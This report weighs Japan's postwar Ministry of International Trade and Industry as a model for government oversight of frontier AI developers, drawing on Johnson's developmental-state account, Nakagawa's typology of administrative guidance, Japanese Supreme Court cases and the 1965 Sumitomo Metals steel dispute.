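# Japan's MITI as a model for government oversight of frontier AI developers: what transfers and what does not

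## MITI and the idea of the developmental state

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) handled industry and foreign trade for the Japanese government from May 1949 to January 2001. It is best known for the 1950s and 1960s, when a fairly small body of career officials steered some of the country's largest companies, often by asking them to do things that no law required. Scholars still disagree about how much those officials achieved. Their methods are of interest again because governments now face another group of powerful companies, the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose technology tends to change faster than legislators can write rules for it. Could a public body oversee these developers roughly as MITI dealt with steelmakers and electronics firms?

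### What MITI was

MITI was created in 1949 by reorganising an older ministry. The government had set up the Ministry of Commerce and Industry in 1925, turned it into the Ministry of Munitions in 1943, and turned it back after the surrender in 1945. Most later discussion of MITI starts from *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, a history by the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982), who stressed how little the staff changed through these reorganisations. The postwar purge of wartime officials hardly touched the ministry. Until 1976, every man who held MITI's top career post, administrative vice-minister, had entered the service by 1944.

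MITI oversaw exports and imports, investment in factories, energy, some pollution control, and any industry that no other ministry had claimed. Johnson remarks that its responsibilities ranged from bicycle racing to the price of electricity. Its power came from a few approvals that companies could not do without. Japan was short of foreign currency, and until 1964 the government rationed it through a foreign exchange budget under MITI's control, so a manufacturer that needed imported ore or machinery needed an allocation. Under the Foreign Capital Law of 1950, a company that wanted to license a foreign patent also needed MITI's consent. Before consenting, officials commonly pressed the foreign seller to lower the royalties.

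The economy meanwhile grew at a rate that surprised the Japanese themselves. By Johnson's figures, national output rose from an index of 100 in 1951–53 to 248 ten years later and 664 ten years after that, or just under 10 per cent a year for two decades. Manufacturing output rose from 100 to 1,350. Most of this production was for the home market. Exports made up about 11 per cent of output between 1953 and 1972, roughly half the share in the industrial countries of Western Europe. Textiles fell from about 30 per cent of exports in the early 1950s to 8 per cent in the early 1960s, while machinery rose from 14 to 39 per cent. Whether MITI caused the growth is disputed, but Johnson reports that nearly all Japanese analysts, including some deeply hostile to the ministry, credited the government with the move into heavy industry and chemicals.

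MITI's control over industry weakened as Japan opened its markets. The government removed currency controls, and companies found their own capital. *Japan's New Industrial Policy* recounts how policy moved steadily toward liberalisation from the 1980s. In 2001, a government-wide reorganisation replaced MITI with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which still exists.

### Johnson's account

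When Johnson wrote, several popular explanations of the Japanese "miracle" gave the state little credit. Some credited a cultural gift for cooperation, and many economists credited ordinary market forces. Other writers pointed to special institutions such as lifetime employment, or to a "free ride" on American defence, open export markets and cheap foreign technology. Johnson accepted part of each explanation. But he noted that the Japanese had not cooperated during almost half of the fifty years he studied, and that the government had sometimes arranged the cooperation that did occur. Lifetime employment and the other special institutions dated mostly from the twentieth century, and officials had built or reinforced many of them. Foreign technology was hardly a free ride, because every licence for it went through MITI.

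This part of his case bears on whether other countries can use the model. If Japanese officials engineered the cooperation, officials elsewhere might be able to learn how, but they would have nothing to copy if it came from Japanese culture.

His own explanation was the developmental state, which makes economic development its first aim and directs private companies towards it without owning them. He defined it using a contrast borrowed from the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf. A market-rational state, such as the United States, sets the rules of competition and leaves the results to the companies competing. American antitrust law deals with how large a firm may become, but on Johnson's reading the US government did not consider which industries the country ought to have. A plan-rational state decides which industries it ought to have and then tries to develop them.

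Johnson distinguished Japan's plan-rational state from the Soviet economies, which he called "plan ideological" because their rulers valued state ownership for its own sake and did not count evidence of failure against it. Japan's government, by contrast, had tried running enterprises itself after 1868, but it ran into corruption and ineffective monopolies and began turning to private firms within about fifteen years.

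He did not think the plan-rational state was better at everything. It needs a goal that nearly everyone accepts, and it drifts when the goal is in doubt, as Japan did after the oil shock of 1973. It is also slow to notice harm that lies outside the goal, and Japan kept pushing industrial growth long after serious environmental damage had become common knowledge. Once the Japanese government made pollution a priority, however, he judged that it acted more effectively than the American government. He also thought that plan-rational systems were best at routine problems and market-rational systems at critical ones, because their rules, procedures and clear executive responsibility help people to act when a problem is unfamiliar or of unknown size. That is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to use MITI's methods on advanced AI, where the risks people worry about are mostly unfamiliar.

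### The four elements of the model

In his last chapter, Johnson reduced the system to four elements. *Japanese Political Economy and Industrial Policy*, a set of reading notes posted online, reproduces long passages of the chapter.

The first element of Johnson's model is a small, inexpensive bureaucracy that recruits the best managerial talent in the country. It chooses which industries to develop, finds the quickest way to develop them, and supervises competition within them. Johnson wanted some engineers but a majority of generalists educated in law and economics, whom he preferred to call managers. They would change posts frequently and retire by 55. MITI fitted this description. Johnson found that until the 1970s, only two of its higher career officials held doctorates in economics. An objection in the reading notes to this preference for generalists is that people who want to shape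 technology have to understand it, which is hard to dismiss in the case of AI.

The model also requires a political system that lets these officials act without politicians constantly overruling them. The legislature and the courts keep what Johnson called "safety valve" functions, stepping in when the bureaucracy goes too far and otherwise holding off interest groups that would disrupt policy. Japan's parliament, the Diet, amended the government's budget only once between 1955 and the mid-1970s, to trim defence spending in 1972. Johnson's non-Japanese example was the US Congress's relationship to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

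The third element is a set of methods that work with the market. Companies stay private and keep competing, while the state changes what is profitable. MITI's methods included tariffs and import limits to protect industry, and cheap loans, subsidies, tax relief on new machinery and licences for foreign technology to encourage it. Johnson ranked administrative guidance first, meaning requests from officials that were not legally binding. He wrote that the government seldom issued direct orders, but firms that acted on its signals got capital, tax breaks and approvals more easily. Sceptics have called the idea of a "market-conforming" policy a muddle, because a policy either alters what the market would have produced or it does not. That seems right about outcomes, but the phrase makes more sense as a description of means. Even then, MITI and its predecessors took decades to settle on those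 means, and from about 1935 to 1955 the state controlled industry with what Johnson called a "hard hand".

The last element is a pilot agency, one ministry that coordinates industrial policy across the government. MITI was never designed for the role, and it had rivals in the ministries of finance, foreign affairs and others. Johnson traced many of its most important powers to jurisdictional fights with other ministries, including some that it lost.

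He wrote that his history should give pause to anyone who thinks Japanese industrial policy would be easy to install in another society. But he thought Americans should study MITI if economic mobilisation ever became a national priority. He considered its counterpart in Washington to be the Department of Defense, rather than the Department of Commerce, because Defense also worked towards a strategic goal.

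### Frontier AI developers, and what overseeing them means

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, each of which can write, program, analyse data and do many other kinds of work. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the leading ones.

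Drawing the boundary in law is difficult. Regulators have often used a measure of size. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected to one such threshold for reporting because it was set just above the largest model then in use and so excluded every system in use.

Oversight here means finding out what developers are doing, judging the risk, and being able to change or stop the activity. It applies to the company as well as to its products. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules about particular models belong inside a wider regime covering all of the developer's activities, some of which have nothing to do with any model's properties. Its examples are how a company handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. MITI also dealt with companies and their plans more than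 with single products.

Promoting an industry is different from overseeing it. A ministry that promotes an industry wants it to grow, and so do the companies in it. A body that oversees the industry has to be willing to ask for things that cost the companies money or slow them down. Some proposals for AI combine the two roles. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, for example, gives oversight the goals of protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. The distinction is still useful because MITI was mainly a promoter, and its record in that role is not automatically evidence about oversight.

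### The argument for borrowing from MITI

People who design institutions for AI have usually looked to models other than MITI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases its proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that governments can be sure no developer is secretly training a dangerous model. The AI Now Institute has examined how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. If anyone has published a proposal to oversee AI developers the way MITI oversaw industry, it is not well known. This report therefore builds the comparison from two separate literatures, one on Japanese industrial policy and one on AI regulation.

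The comparison with MITI has practical relevance because officials already steer AI developers by informal means. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. MITI is the best-documented case of a government that worked this way for decades.

The argument for transfer has four premises, which the following sections test.

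1. MITI changed what companies did.
2. It did so through guidance, levers (things a company needs that the government can grant or withhold), expert officials and close ties to industry.
3. The same means can serve safety as well as growth.
4. The conditions that made them work in Japan exist around frontier AI, or governments can create them.

If all four hold, a small and expert public body could oversee frontier developers largely by request.

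To use MITI as a model for oversight, we need to show only that it changed companies' behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that it made Japan rich. A ministry can get companies to do what it wants and still pick the wrong industries. Even the weaker claim needs evidence, because a company that follows advice it already agreed with has not changed its behaviour. Johnson admitted that he could not prove that any particular industry would have failed to grow without the government. He proposed comparing how an industry actually developed with an estimate of how it would have developed without the policy, and a test of oversight would need the same kind of comparison.

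This list of means doesn't show how much each one contributed to MITI's influence. If that influence came almost entirely from currency allocations, and little of it from expertise and courtesy, then an AI office with brilliant staff and good relations with developers, but nothing to withhold from them, would be copying the parts of MITI that mattered least.

The analogy looks most strained when the goal shifts from growth to safety. MITI mostly asked companies to do things that would make them bigger, and it had capital and licences to offer in return. An overseer of AI would sometimes ask a developer to delay a product while its competitors went ahead. MITI did sometimes seek restraint. It coordinated investment so that companies would not all build plants at once, and in 1981 it oversaw limits on car exports to the United States. In both cases, though, restraint arguably served the whole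 industry, by preventing a glut or heading off American trade barriers. A safety request may offer companies no such common benefit, or none they can see at the time.

Several of the conditions in Johnson's account were peculiar to their period: a chronic shortage of foreign currency, a parliament that left the budget alone, and ministries that drew the most talented graduates of the best universities. A government that wanted to copy MITI today would have to find substitutes for these. Advanced chips, electricity and public contracts are the obvious substitutes for foreign currency, but a developer with private investors and data centres in several countries may not depend on any one government the way a Japanese manufacturer depended on MITI in 1955.

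## Administrative guidance: official requests without legal force

The phrase "administrative guidance" (*gyosei shido*), for the non-binding requests that Johnson ranked first among MITI's methods, began as bureaucratic jargon. According to the legal scholar Takehisa Nakagawa's *Administrative Guidance* (1998), the media made it famous in the 1960s and 1970s, especially during the 1973 oil crisis, when MITI gave the major oil companies informal directions on prices and production. Other ministries, prefectures and city halls also issued guidance, and two of the three leading court cases about it concern apartment buildings.

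### The legal definition

Japan's parliament first wrote a general definition of administrative guidance into law in 1993, in the *Administrative Procedure Act*. Article 2, in Japanese Law Translation's English version, covers any guidance, recommendation or advice in which a public body asks specified persons to do or refrain from something to achieve an administrative aim. The request must meet two conditions.

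Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, administrative guidance cannot create legal rights or duties. The Act's definition of guidance excludes dispositions, which are exercises of public authority such as granting a licence or imposing a duty.

Guidance must also fall within the duties of the body that issues it. This condition is loose, because a Japanese ministry can meet it by relying on its founding statute, which lists the matters the ministry looks after. It does not need one of the separate statutes that create particular schemes, such as a permit system with its own requirements and penalties. MITI's founding statute put it in charge of promoting, improving and adjusting the production, distribution and consumption of minerals and manufactured goods, which covers most of what an industrial company does. Its officials could therefore make requests on subjects for which parliament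 had set up no programme. An AI office with a similarly broad founding law could ask a developer for almost anything connected with safety from the day it opened.

Guidance is easy to confuse with other tools. Suppose an official wants a developer to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. With guidance, the official asks that developer to run the test but does not legally require it. An order would make the test a legal duty. A licence condition would also require the test, and the developer could lose its licence by skipping it. A published standard would describe the test for all developers, and its legal force would depend on the law behind it. In a negotiated agreement, the developer would promise to run the test, usually in return for something, and the promise might be enforceable as a contract.

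In practice, guidance is not always clearly distinct from formal rules. Some statutes mention it. The Oil Industry Law of 1962, for example, let MITI recommend a lower price when it judged that oil companies were charging too much, but the recommendation was not binding. Officials also tend to write down a request they make of many companies, and it then looks much like a published standard.

### Nakagawa's six types

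Japanese lawyers commonly sort guidance by its function, as promotional, regulatory or arranging. Nakagawa finds that these groups overlap too much to help decide cases, so he sorts guidance by who asks whom and for what purpose. He identifies six types and illustrates them mostly with permits for industrial waste sites. In types A to C, the agency pursues a goal that is not in any statute. In types D to F, the legislature has set the goal, and the agency departs only from the prescribed way of reaching it. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

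In **Type A** guidance, an agency asks a company to meet the agency's own standard, one that the law does not require. For example, a local government might fear that a landfill will leak into drinking water, even though the operator satisfies every national rule. National law does not let the local government impose stronger protection or a payment towards future clean-up by ordinance, so it can only ask for them. MITI's request in the 1980s that carmakers restrain their exports was also Type A guidance. If the law required AI developers to test for cyberattack skills, an AI office would be issuing Type A guidance by asking them to test for biological weapons knowledge as well.

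In **Type B**, officials intervene in a private dispute. Neighbours oppose the landfill for reasons that no statute recognises, such as the view. Officials press the operator to meet the neighbours, perhaps while holding back the permit, but leave the terms of any settlement to the two sides. Similarly, an AI developer might want to publish flaws that its model found in widely used software, while the software's makers want more time. An official could urge them to agree on a date without proposing one.

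**Type C** deals with an emergency that legislators did not foresee. The governor withholds permits that meet every existing rule because new research suggests that no known technology can contain a chemical in the waste. This type probably matters most for advanced AI. If a developer discovered that a released model had a dangerous capability that nobody had thought to test for, the office might ask the developer to halt access while the two worked out what to do.

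In **Type D** guidance, an agency has a statutory power and asks the people affected to help decide how to use it. For example, where the law tells a ministry to pick the best applicant for a cable television licence, the ministry has instead asked the likely applicants to agree on who will apply, and then licensed that one. Officials who must approve developers' security plans could likewise invite the developers to draft common terms. It is doubtful whether a statute that gives a decision to an agency allows the agency to share it in this way, and companies that settle such things together may be forming a cartel.

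In **Type E**, the agency has already made a decision within its discretion but presents it to the company only as persuasion. In a 1982 case from Tokyo's Nakano Ward, the ward chief feared a violent clash between a builder and its neighbours, and so withheld a permit for oversized trucks for five months while urging the builder to settle. The Supreme Court accepted the delay as a reasonable use of discretion under the Road Law. More often, a regulator has in effect decided not to punish a violation and keeps asking the violator to stop. An AI regulator would be doing this if it could fine developers for late incident reports but only sent reminders.

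In **Type F**, the official is ready to issue a formal order but asks first, to spare both sides the procedure. For example, a regulator might ask a developer to fix a security flaw by Friday, with an order already drafted in case it does not. The developer could receive the same letter under Type E, but there the official is not prepared to follow it with an order.

Nakagawa's main complaint is that the single label "administrative guidance" hides the policymaking in types A, B and C. Calling a request voluntary describes the means without explaining who authorised the goal. The complaint applies with some force to AI, because in a country with few AI statutes, nearly everything an AI office asked for would fall into those three types.

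### Three Supreme Court decisions

**The oil cartel, 1984.** In February 1971, as producing countries pushed up the price of crude, the head of a MITI bureau told the oil companies' association to contact the ministry before its members raised their prices. Officials then got the companies to absorb ten cents of the increase on each barrel and told them how far the price of each product could rise. In later rounds MITI mostly waited for the industry to propose increases, then approved or rejected them, sometimes making further requests. In June 1973 a section chief approved increases for July, then asked for a month's delay, partly because parliament was in session. The industry agreed, but the smallest of the fourteen distributors raised some prices in July anyway, and MITI let it pass.

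During 1973, the companies' sales executives agreed five times on how much to raise the price of each product and when. Prosecutors charged them with running a cartel, and the executives answered that they had been following MITI's guidance.

The Supreme Court of Japan held that MITI's guidance was lawful even though the Oil Industry Law gave no direct basis for it. Under the Court's test, guidance on prices is acceptable if circumstances make it necessary, officials use socially acceptable methods, and the guidance does not in substance conflict with the ultimate aim of competition law, which is to protect consumers and the healthy development of the economy. Companies that cooperate with lawful guidance do not act illegally, even if their agreement looks like a breach of the Antimonopoly Law. The Court also accepted that the companies could meet to draw up a joint proposal for a price ceiling,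 because raising prices without MITI's approval was extremely difficult in practice.

But the defendants had agreed to raise prices together to whatever ceiling MITI approved, and the Court did not regard that as cooperation with guidance. It upheld most of the convictions and acquitted two companies and one executive for reasons particular to them.

The ruling's scope is uncertain. Nakagawa reads it as limited to emergencies like the oil shock, and in 1998 knew of no later case in which a court had excused an illegal act on this ground. The judgment's general test is worded a little more loosely, requiring only circumstances that make guidance necessary. The Court uses the word "emergency" when it turns to the facts.

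**The building permit, 1985.** In October 1972 a developer applied to the Tokyo government for approval of an apartment block. By law, the building inspector had 21 days to check the plans against the regulations. Neighbours objected that the building would block their sunlight and cause wind, and in December city officials asked the developer to settle with them. The developer cooperated, holding more than ten meetings. The inspector had finished the review by 26 December and found nothing wrong, but withheld approval. In February 1973 Tokyo announced new height limits that would take effect in April. It asked the developer to redesign the block to meet them and made clear that it would not approve the plans until the dispute was over. On 1 March the developer complained to a review board. It paid the neighbours to settle at the end of the month, got its approval on 2 April, and sued for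 the cost of the delay.

The Supreme Court of Japan ruled that an agency may withhold an approval for a reasonable time while the applicant is voluntarily cooperating with guidance. Once the applicant sincerely and clearly refuses to keep cooperating while the approval is withheld, the agency must decide, unless the refusal would offend the ordinary sense of justice when the applicant's loss is weighed against the public need. The Court found no such circumstances in this case and treated the complaint of 1 March as a sincere and clear refusal, so Tokyo owed damages for the delay after that date.

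Tokyo owed damages for only about a month of the delay. It owed nothing for the previous two months, when the plans already complied with every regulation and the developer was still talking to its neighbours. If an AI office could hold back a release on the same terms, an AI developer that wanted to seem cooperative might lose much of a model's commercial life before it had any legal claim.

**Musashino, 1993.** By 1971, apartment construction in Musashino, a city near Tokyo, had outpaced the supply of schools and nurseries. That year the city issued a guideline, after consulting its assembly but without passing an ordinance. It asked developers of larger projects to contribute to new schools, usually 544,000 yen per apartment, and warned that the city might refuse water and other services to those who did not comply. When one construction company ignored the guideline, the city refused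 water even to the people who had moved into the finished building. Prosecutors charged the mayor under the Water Supply Act, and a court convicted him.

Another developer planned a three-storey block in 1977. It had already agreed to lend the city land for a park and to give the city land for a road when it asked for a smaller school contribution or more time to pay. Officials refused because there was no precedent. The developer paid 15,232,000 yen and later sued to get the money back.

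The lower courts rejected the claim, partly because the developer had not protested very hard. The Supreme Court looked instead at the wording of the guideline and how the city applied it. Asking for a donation is lawful if the donor is free to refuse. Here the city had backed its request with a sanction the law did not allow, and anyone who wanted to build had to pay. That made the guidance an illegal use of public authority, even though its purpose was reasonable and many residents supported it. The city repaid the sum in a settlement. The Court ruled on 18 February 1993, as Yamamoto (山本) notes in *行政指導の違法性に関する一考察*, an article on when guidance is illegal. A footnote in Nakagawa's article mistakenly gives the case the date and citation of the 1982 Nakano truck-permit decision.

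Scholars have debated whether the two building cases are consistent. The 1985 decision depended largely on what the developer said, but in 1993 the Court paid little attention to whether the developer had refused. Yamamoto attributes to Nakagawa one explanation, that the Court saw less reason to be lenient with a city that wanted money than with one that was trying to calm a dispute.

Yamamoto thinks the Court got both cases wrong. He argues that an inspector who has found that plans comply must approve them, and that guidance cannot make an illegal delay lawful. If Tokyo needed the power to wait, it should have asked parliament for it. This objection seems strong. On the Musashino ruling, Yamamoto argues that guidance binds nobody, so it can't be illegal, and that the developer should have refused to pay and gone to court. This is less convincing, because the developer's architect had warned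 that without the contribution the city would refuse water and sewerage, which would make it impossible to build. The Court was surely right to count that as pressure.

### The rules added in 1993

Parliament passed the Administrative Procedure Act nine months after the Musashino decision. The Act's chapter on guidance turns parts of the case law into general rules. Officials must keep in mind that a request depends entirely on voluntary cooperation, and they may not treat anyone worse for refusing (Article 32). Once an applicant has declined to withdraw or change an application, officials may not obstruct it by continuing to ask (Article 33).

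The Act also forbids officials from pushing a company into compliance by hinting at a licensing power that they cannot use or do not intend to use (Article 34). MITI's influence had often depended on companies knowing what else it controlled, as when it threatened the coal imports of the steelmaker Sumitomo Metals in 1965.

Other provisions limit secrecy. An official must make clear the purpose and content of the request and who is responsible for it, and must put this in writing if the company asks, unless a special obstacle prevents it (Article 35). Under a 2014 amendment, an official who mentions a licensing power must also tell the company which provision grants it and why the conditions for using it are met. When an agency plans to make the same request of several parties, it must normally publish guidelines first (Article 36). That rule would apply to much of an AI office's work, because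 there are only a handful of frontier developers and most safety concerns apply to all of them.

The 2014 amendment also lets anyone who believes a company is breaking the law ask the responsible agency to issue an order, or guidance that has a basis in statute. The agency must then investigate (Article 36-3). The amendment also lets a company ask an agency to stop guidance that goes beyond the statute it is based on (Article 36-2).

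The chapter has large gaps, however. It sets no penalty for an official who ignores it. It also exempts guidance from local governments, so it would not have covered Musashino, although Yamamoto describes the city's refusal of water as a clear breach of Article 32 by today's standards. According to Japanese Law Translation's text, the chapter also exempts guidance whose direct purpose is to collect information that an agency needs for its duties. This matters a great deal for AI, because much of oversight consists of finding out what developers are doing. An official who asked a developer for test results or training plans would owe it none of the chapter's protections.

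### The case for and against informality

The best argument for guidance is speed. MITI had price ceilings in place for each oil product within about two months of first contacting the industry, without a new law. The Supreme Court gave weight to this in 1984, accepting that officials need to respond flexibly to a changing situation and that the formal tools in the Oil Industry Law would have been inadequate. Guidance is also easy to correct. An official who asks for the wrong test can ask for a different one the following week, whereas changing a test written into a statute may take years. Guidance also saves the agency a formal proceeding when a company fixes a problem on request.

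These advantages are greater where the technology moves quickly. But guidance is poorly documented. In the oil case, the executives met without the association's staff and kept no minutes, hoping to keep the association out of trouble with the competition authority. Their statements to prosecutors hardly mentioned MITI's guidance, and the Supreme Court complained about the investigation. Judges with the full case file had trouble establishing what officials had asked for, so the public had little chance of knowing at the time.

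Court review also came late. The Supreme Court ruled on the oil companies' conduct about ten years after the event, on the Tokyo permit after twelve, and on the Musashino payment after fifteen. MITI's ordinary requests to industry rarely reached the courts. A company that expects to need its ministry again has good reason not to sue. Nakagawa noted in 1998 that Type A guidance was reputedly everywhere in national economic regulation, but that no court had yet issued a substantial opinion on it.

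A more basic objection is that officials end up making policy that the legislature never considered, or that even contradicts what it enacted. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, a law review article on Japanese competition policy, lists guidance among the ways the government came to tolerate cartels after the American occupation ended in 1952, although the Antimonopoly Law was still in force. The legislature can overrule the officials, but only if it knows what they have been asking for.

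For AI, though, the most worrying evidence may be about enforcement. Nakagawa cites Japanese research on fire prevention, clean water and industrial waste, which are all closer to AI safety than steel or car production is. Inspectors in these fields issued formal orders only for exceptionally serious offences. Otherwise they kept on persuading, almost indefinitely, and some of the researchers found that many violations were not properly remedied. Nakagawa gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how bad the results were. Still, these regulators seldom used the legal powers they had, which suggests that a statutory backstop (a power to order or penalise, held in reserve) does little good if companies learn that officials will never use it.

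The American legal scholar John Haley saw the same pattern across the Japanese state. According to Taylor (2009), in *Japanese Commercial Transactions and Sanctions Revisited*, Haley held that the state had an elaborate system of law but kept its formal sanctions weak and relied on social norms to secure compliance. Haley argued that when sanctions are weak, a rule holds only as long as people agree with it. That is a serious limitation for AI oversight, because the requests that matter most would be the ones a developer disagreed with. Taylor adds that Japan came to rely more on formal law after its boom ended around 1990, though Haley saw more continuity than change.

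Informal requests also raise a problem when several companies have to act together. A developer that agrees to delay a model will want to know that its competitors are delaying too, and the obvious way to find out is to talk to them. But competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On the Japanese Supreme Court's reasoning, developers could probably cooperate with a lawful request to delay, but would lose their protection if they agreed on anything beyond what officials had asked for. They would need to be able to prove exactly what the request was, which is a good reason for an AI office to put it in writing whether or not anyone asks.

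## Why companies complied with MITI, and when they refused

Most companies complied with most of MITI's requests, although the law let them refuse. The usual explanation is that the ministry controlled other things they needed. For example, a steelmaker that refused a request about output might later need the ministry's permission to import coal.

Companies also complied for reasons other than fear. Sometimes the industry had asked for the guidance, and most of its members were glad to follow it. The refusals are therefore more informative, because we can see how officials responded.

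### The levers

**Foreign currency** was MITI's strongest lever in the 1950s. Exporters had to hand over the dollars they earned to the government, which decided how much to spend on each kind of import. MITI then allocated currency to individual companies, which limited how much each could import. If a company had no domestic source for a material, its allocation also limited how much it could produce. Johnson considered the law behind this system the most important instrument of control MITI ever had.

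In principle, officials could cut the allocation of any company that ignored them, but it is less clear how often they did. The American scholar William Lockwood wrote in 1965 that MITI gave currency for raw cotton only to spinning companies that cooperated. The economist Miwa and the legal scholar Ramseyer call this misleading in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (2002). They doubt that MITI ever had much power over what companies produced, and they point out that the law gave officials no discretion over cotton allocations, because each spinner's share depended on how many spindles it had registered with the government. Allocation also gives a government less control if companies can resell what they receive. Hundreds of small companies bought raw cotton from firms that had allocations to spare and spun it on unregistered spindles. This was illegal, but MITI never managed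 to stop it, and by 1961 these companies were spinning nearly 15 per cent of the industry's output.

**Approval of technology imports**, under the Foreign Capital Law, mattered most to companies entering a new field. Officials could approve a contract, ask for changes, or delay it while a rival went ahead. The economists Richard Caves and Masu Uekusa wrote in 1976 that MITI had enforced its guidance partly through currency allocations at first and later through these approvals.

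**State loans** came from the Japan Development Bank (JDB), which lent at subsidised rates. An American government guide for businessmen said that MITI influenced who received these loans, and that its support for a project also helped companies borrow from commercial banks. The claim about commercial banks depends on the theory that the government held interest rates below the market level. More companies would then have wanted loans than the banks could supply, and an official's support might have decided who got one. Miwa and Ramseyer deny that there was such a shortage. They find that banks charged market rates, which varied with the borrower's risk.

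From 1961 to 1970, over a third of the Japan Development Bank's lending went to ocean shipping, an industry under the Ministry of Transport. These subsidised loans required borrowers to accept various government controls. Sanko Steamship disliked the conditions and announced that it would stop taking the loans. It raised its money privately, ignored government policy, and grew faster than any other company in the industry. Between 1964 and 1973, its market value rose from 3.6 billion yen to 514 billion.

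Market value partly measures investors' enthusiasm, and their enthusiasm for Sanko did not last. In 1985 the company collapsed in what was then Japan's largest postwar bankruptcy. Still, cheap loans gave officials influence only over companies that wanted them, and Sanko did without the state's money through the years when the state was supposed to be most powerful.

**Legalised cartels** were a benefit MITI could help an industry obtain. According to *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, the government weakened the Antimonopoly Law by amending it in 1953 and passing "bypass statutes". The amended law allowed companies in a slump to apply for a "depression cartel", in which they could agree to cut output together. Companies that did not want to apply could ask MITI to issue the cuts as guidance instead. They hoped this would keep them out of court, but it did not do so for the oil executives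 of 1973.

Cartels gave MITI officials allies inside the industry. A company that cuts output to hold up prices gains only if its rivals cut too, so most members want someone to pressure those that don't. When MITI applied that pressure, it was partly using its authority on behalf of most companies against a minority.

These levers weakened at different times. In 1959 the government decided to open the economy to more trade. The share of imports free of restrictions, measured by volume, rose from 44 per cent in 1960 to 92 per cent in 1963, and the currency budget ended the following year. Controls on capital loosened more slowly. The government began admitting foreign investment in stages from 1967, and most industries were open by 1973. MITI kept some control over technology contracts into the 1970s, and the Foreign Capital Law lasted until 1980. By 1965 the ministry's best lever, control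 over imports, covered only a short list of goods. Steelmakers could already import iron ore and pig iron freely. Coal imports were still restricted because the ruling party depended on votes from mining villages, and MITI used that restriction when a steelmaker defied it.

### The Sumitomo Metals dispute

Nearly every account of MITI's power includes its fight with Sumitomo Metals. When demand for steel fell in early 1965, the six largest producers (Yawata, Fuji, Nippon Kokan, Kawasaki, Kobe and Sumitomo Metals), who already met regularly to discuss new capacity, began to discuss cutting output. By 26 May a committee of their trade association had decided that they needed to make cuts to hold up prices. By the end of June, MITI's Heavy Industries Bureau had asked the association to organise a cartel at once.

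On 12 July, the presidents of the six companies agreed on production quotas for July to September. Each company would produce at 90 per cent of its rate between October 1964 and March 1965. The private agreement exposed them to prosecution, and none of them could enforce it. A depression cartel would have been legal but equally unenforceable. They took the plan to MITI because they thought its endorsement would solve both problems.

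Sumitomo had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than the others. It accepted a cartel in principle but wanted it to cover only domestic sales. It went along with the first quotas as an emergency measure and kept negotiating. By November the other five had not conceded, and Sumitomo announced it would stop cooperating. MITI told it to cut production to the level the others demanded.

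On 19 November, MITI's vice-minister, Sahashi Shigeru, announced that the ministry would use its legal powers to limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which the company needed for its blast furnaces. Sumitomo answered that this violated its right to manage its own affairs. Later that month, the company said it would sue immediately if MITI tried to punish it.

MITI's threat to restrict Sumitomo's coal was weaker than it sounded. Sumitomo held two months' supply and wanted to produce about 10 per cent more than its quota. If MITI allowed it only enough coal for the quota, Sumitomo would draw a tenth of a month's supply from its stockpile each month, so the stockpile would last twenty months. Miwa and Ramseyer estimate that MITI would have had to cut the company's coal by a third to exhaust the stockpile in six months. Sumitomo said that even then it would import pig iron and keep producing.

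MITI did not go that far. It allocated Sumitomo all the coal the company needed for its quota, and in early December said it would consider leaving exports out of the cartel. The two sides settled in mid-January 1966. Between October and December, Sumitomo had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons of steel, of which it exported 55,000. The industry ignored the exported steel and took only the remaining 33,000 tons off Sumitomo's next quota.

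By the summer, demand had recovered. Sumitomo wanted the limits removed altogether, but the other companies wanted to keep them. In late August, Sumitomo's president said the company had no intention of complying if the industry extended the limits into October. MITI ended them at the end of August, a month before they were due to expire.

### Who won

The standard reading is that MITI won. Johnson wrote that it held firm, although he also recorded that Sumitomo got a larger export quota. The legal scholar Frank Upham gives the fullest version of this reading in *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan* (1987). He writes that the other steelmakers treated Sumitomo as a pariah, and that by December its president was visiting their presidents to pledge his future cooperation. Upham thought the company got only a minor concession, a wider choice of base periods for its 1966 quota, which soon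 meant little because the cartel ended that August. He also thought Sumitomo would probably have lost in court, because the foreign trade laws set such vague standards that it would have struggled to prove MITI had broken them.

Miwa and Ramseyer say that Sumitomo won. Their evidence, mostly newspaper reports from the time with dates and tonnages, is hard to reconcile with a defeat. Sumitomo had asked for exports to be left out of the quota, and the January settlement left them out. Two scholars had earlier reached similar conclusions. Haley wrote that Sumitomo forced MITI to retract the import threat and raise Sumitomo's share of production. The political scientist Kent Calder wrote that Sumitomo went ahead with its expansion plans despite the pressure.

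Judging by the terms of the settlement, the case that Sumitomo won looks stronger. Upham's evidence about the president's visits may well be accurate, but a company can apologise to its rivals after getting most of what it wanted. Miwa and Ramseyer overstate the victory a little, since Sumitomo gave up 33,000 tons and accepted a domestic quota for several more months. They also write that MITI never punished the company, but a coal allocation that covered only the quota could be read as a mild form of the punishment Sahashi had announced.

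The quotas Sumitomo resisted came from the steel companies, and MITI was enforcing what five of the six wanted. In later work on other industries, Upham stressed how MITI's policies helped private cartels. If MITI had to compromise with one company when the rest of the industry was on its side, a request that all six disliked would presumably have been much harder to enforce.

Around the time of the Sumitomo dispute, the oil refiner Idemitsu Kosan also refused to comply, rejecting a production cartel run by its own trade association. The association asked MITI to force Idemitsu to comply. Officials pleaded and negotiated but made no threats, and by September 1966 they had abandoned the production limits. Idemitsu then rejoined the association. A MITI official had told parliament in 1962 that it would be "undesirable" to use the ministry's power over refining capacity to enforce other goals.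 Miwa and Ramseyer found no case before Sumitomo in which MITI had used its trade powers to enforce other goals.

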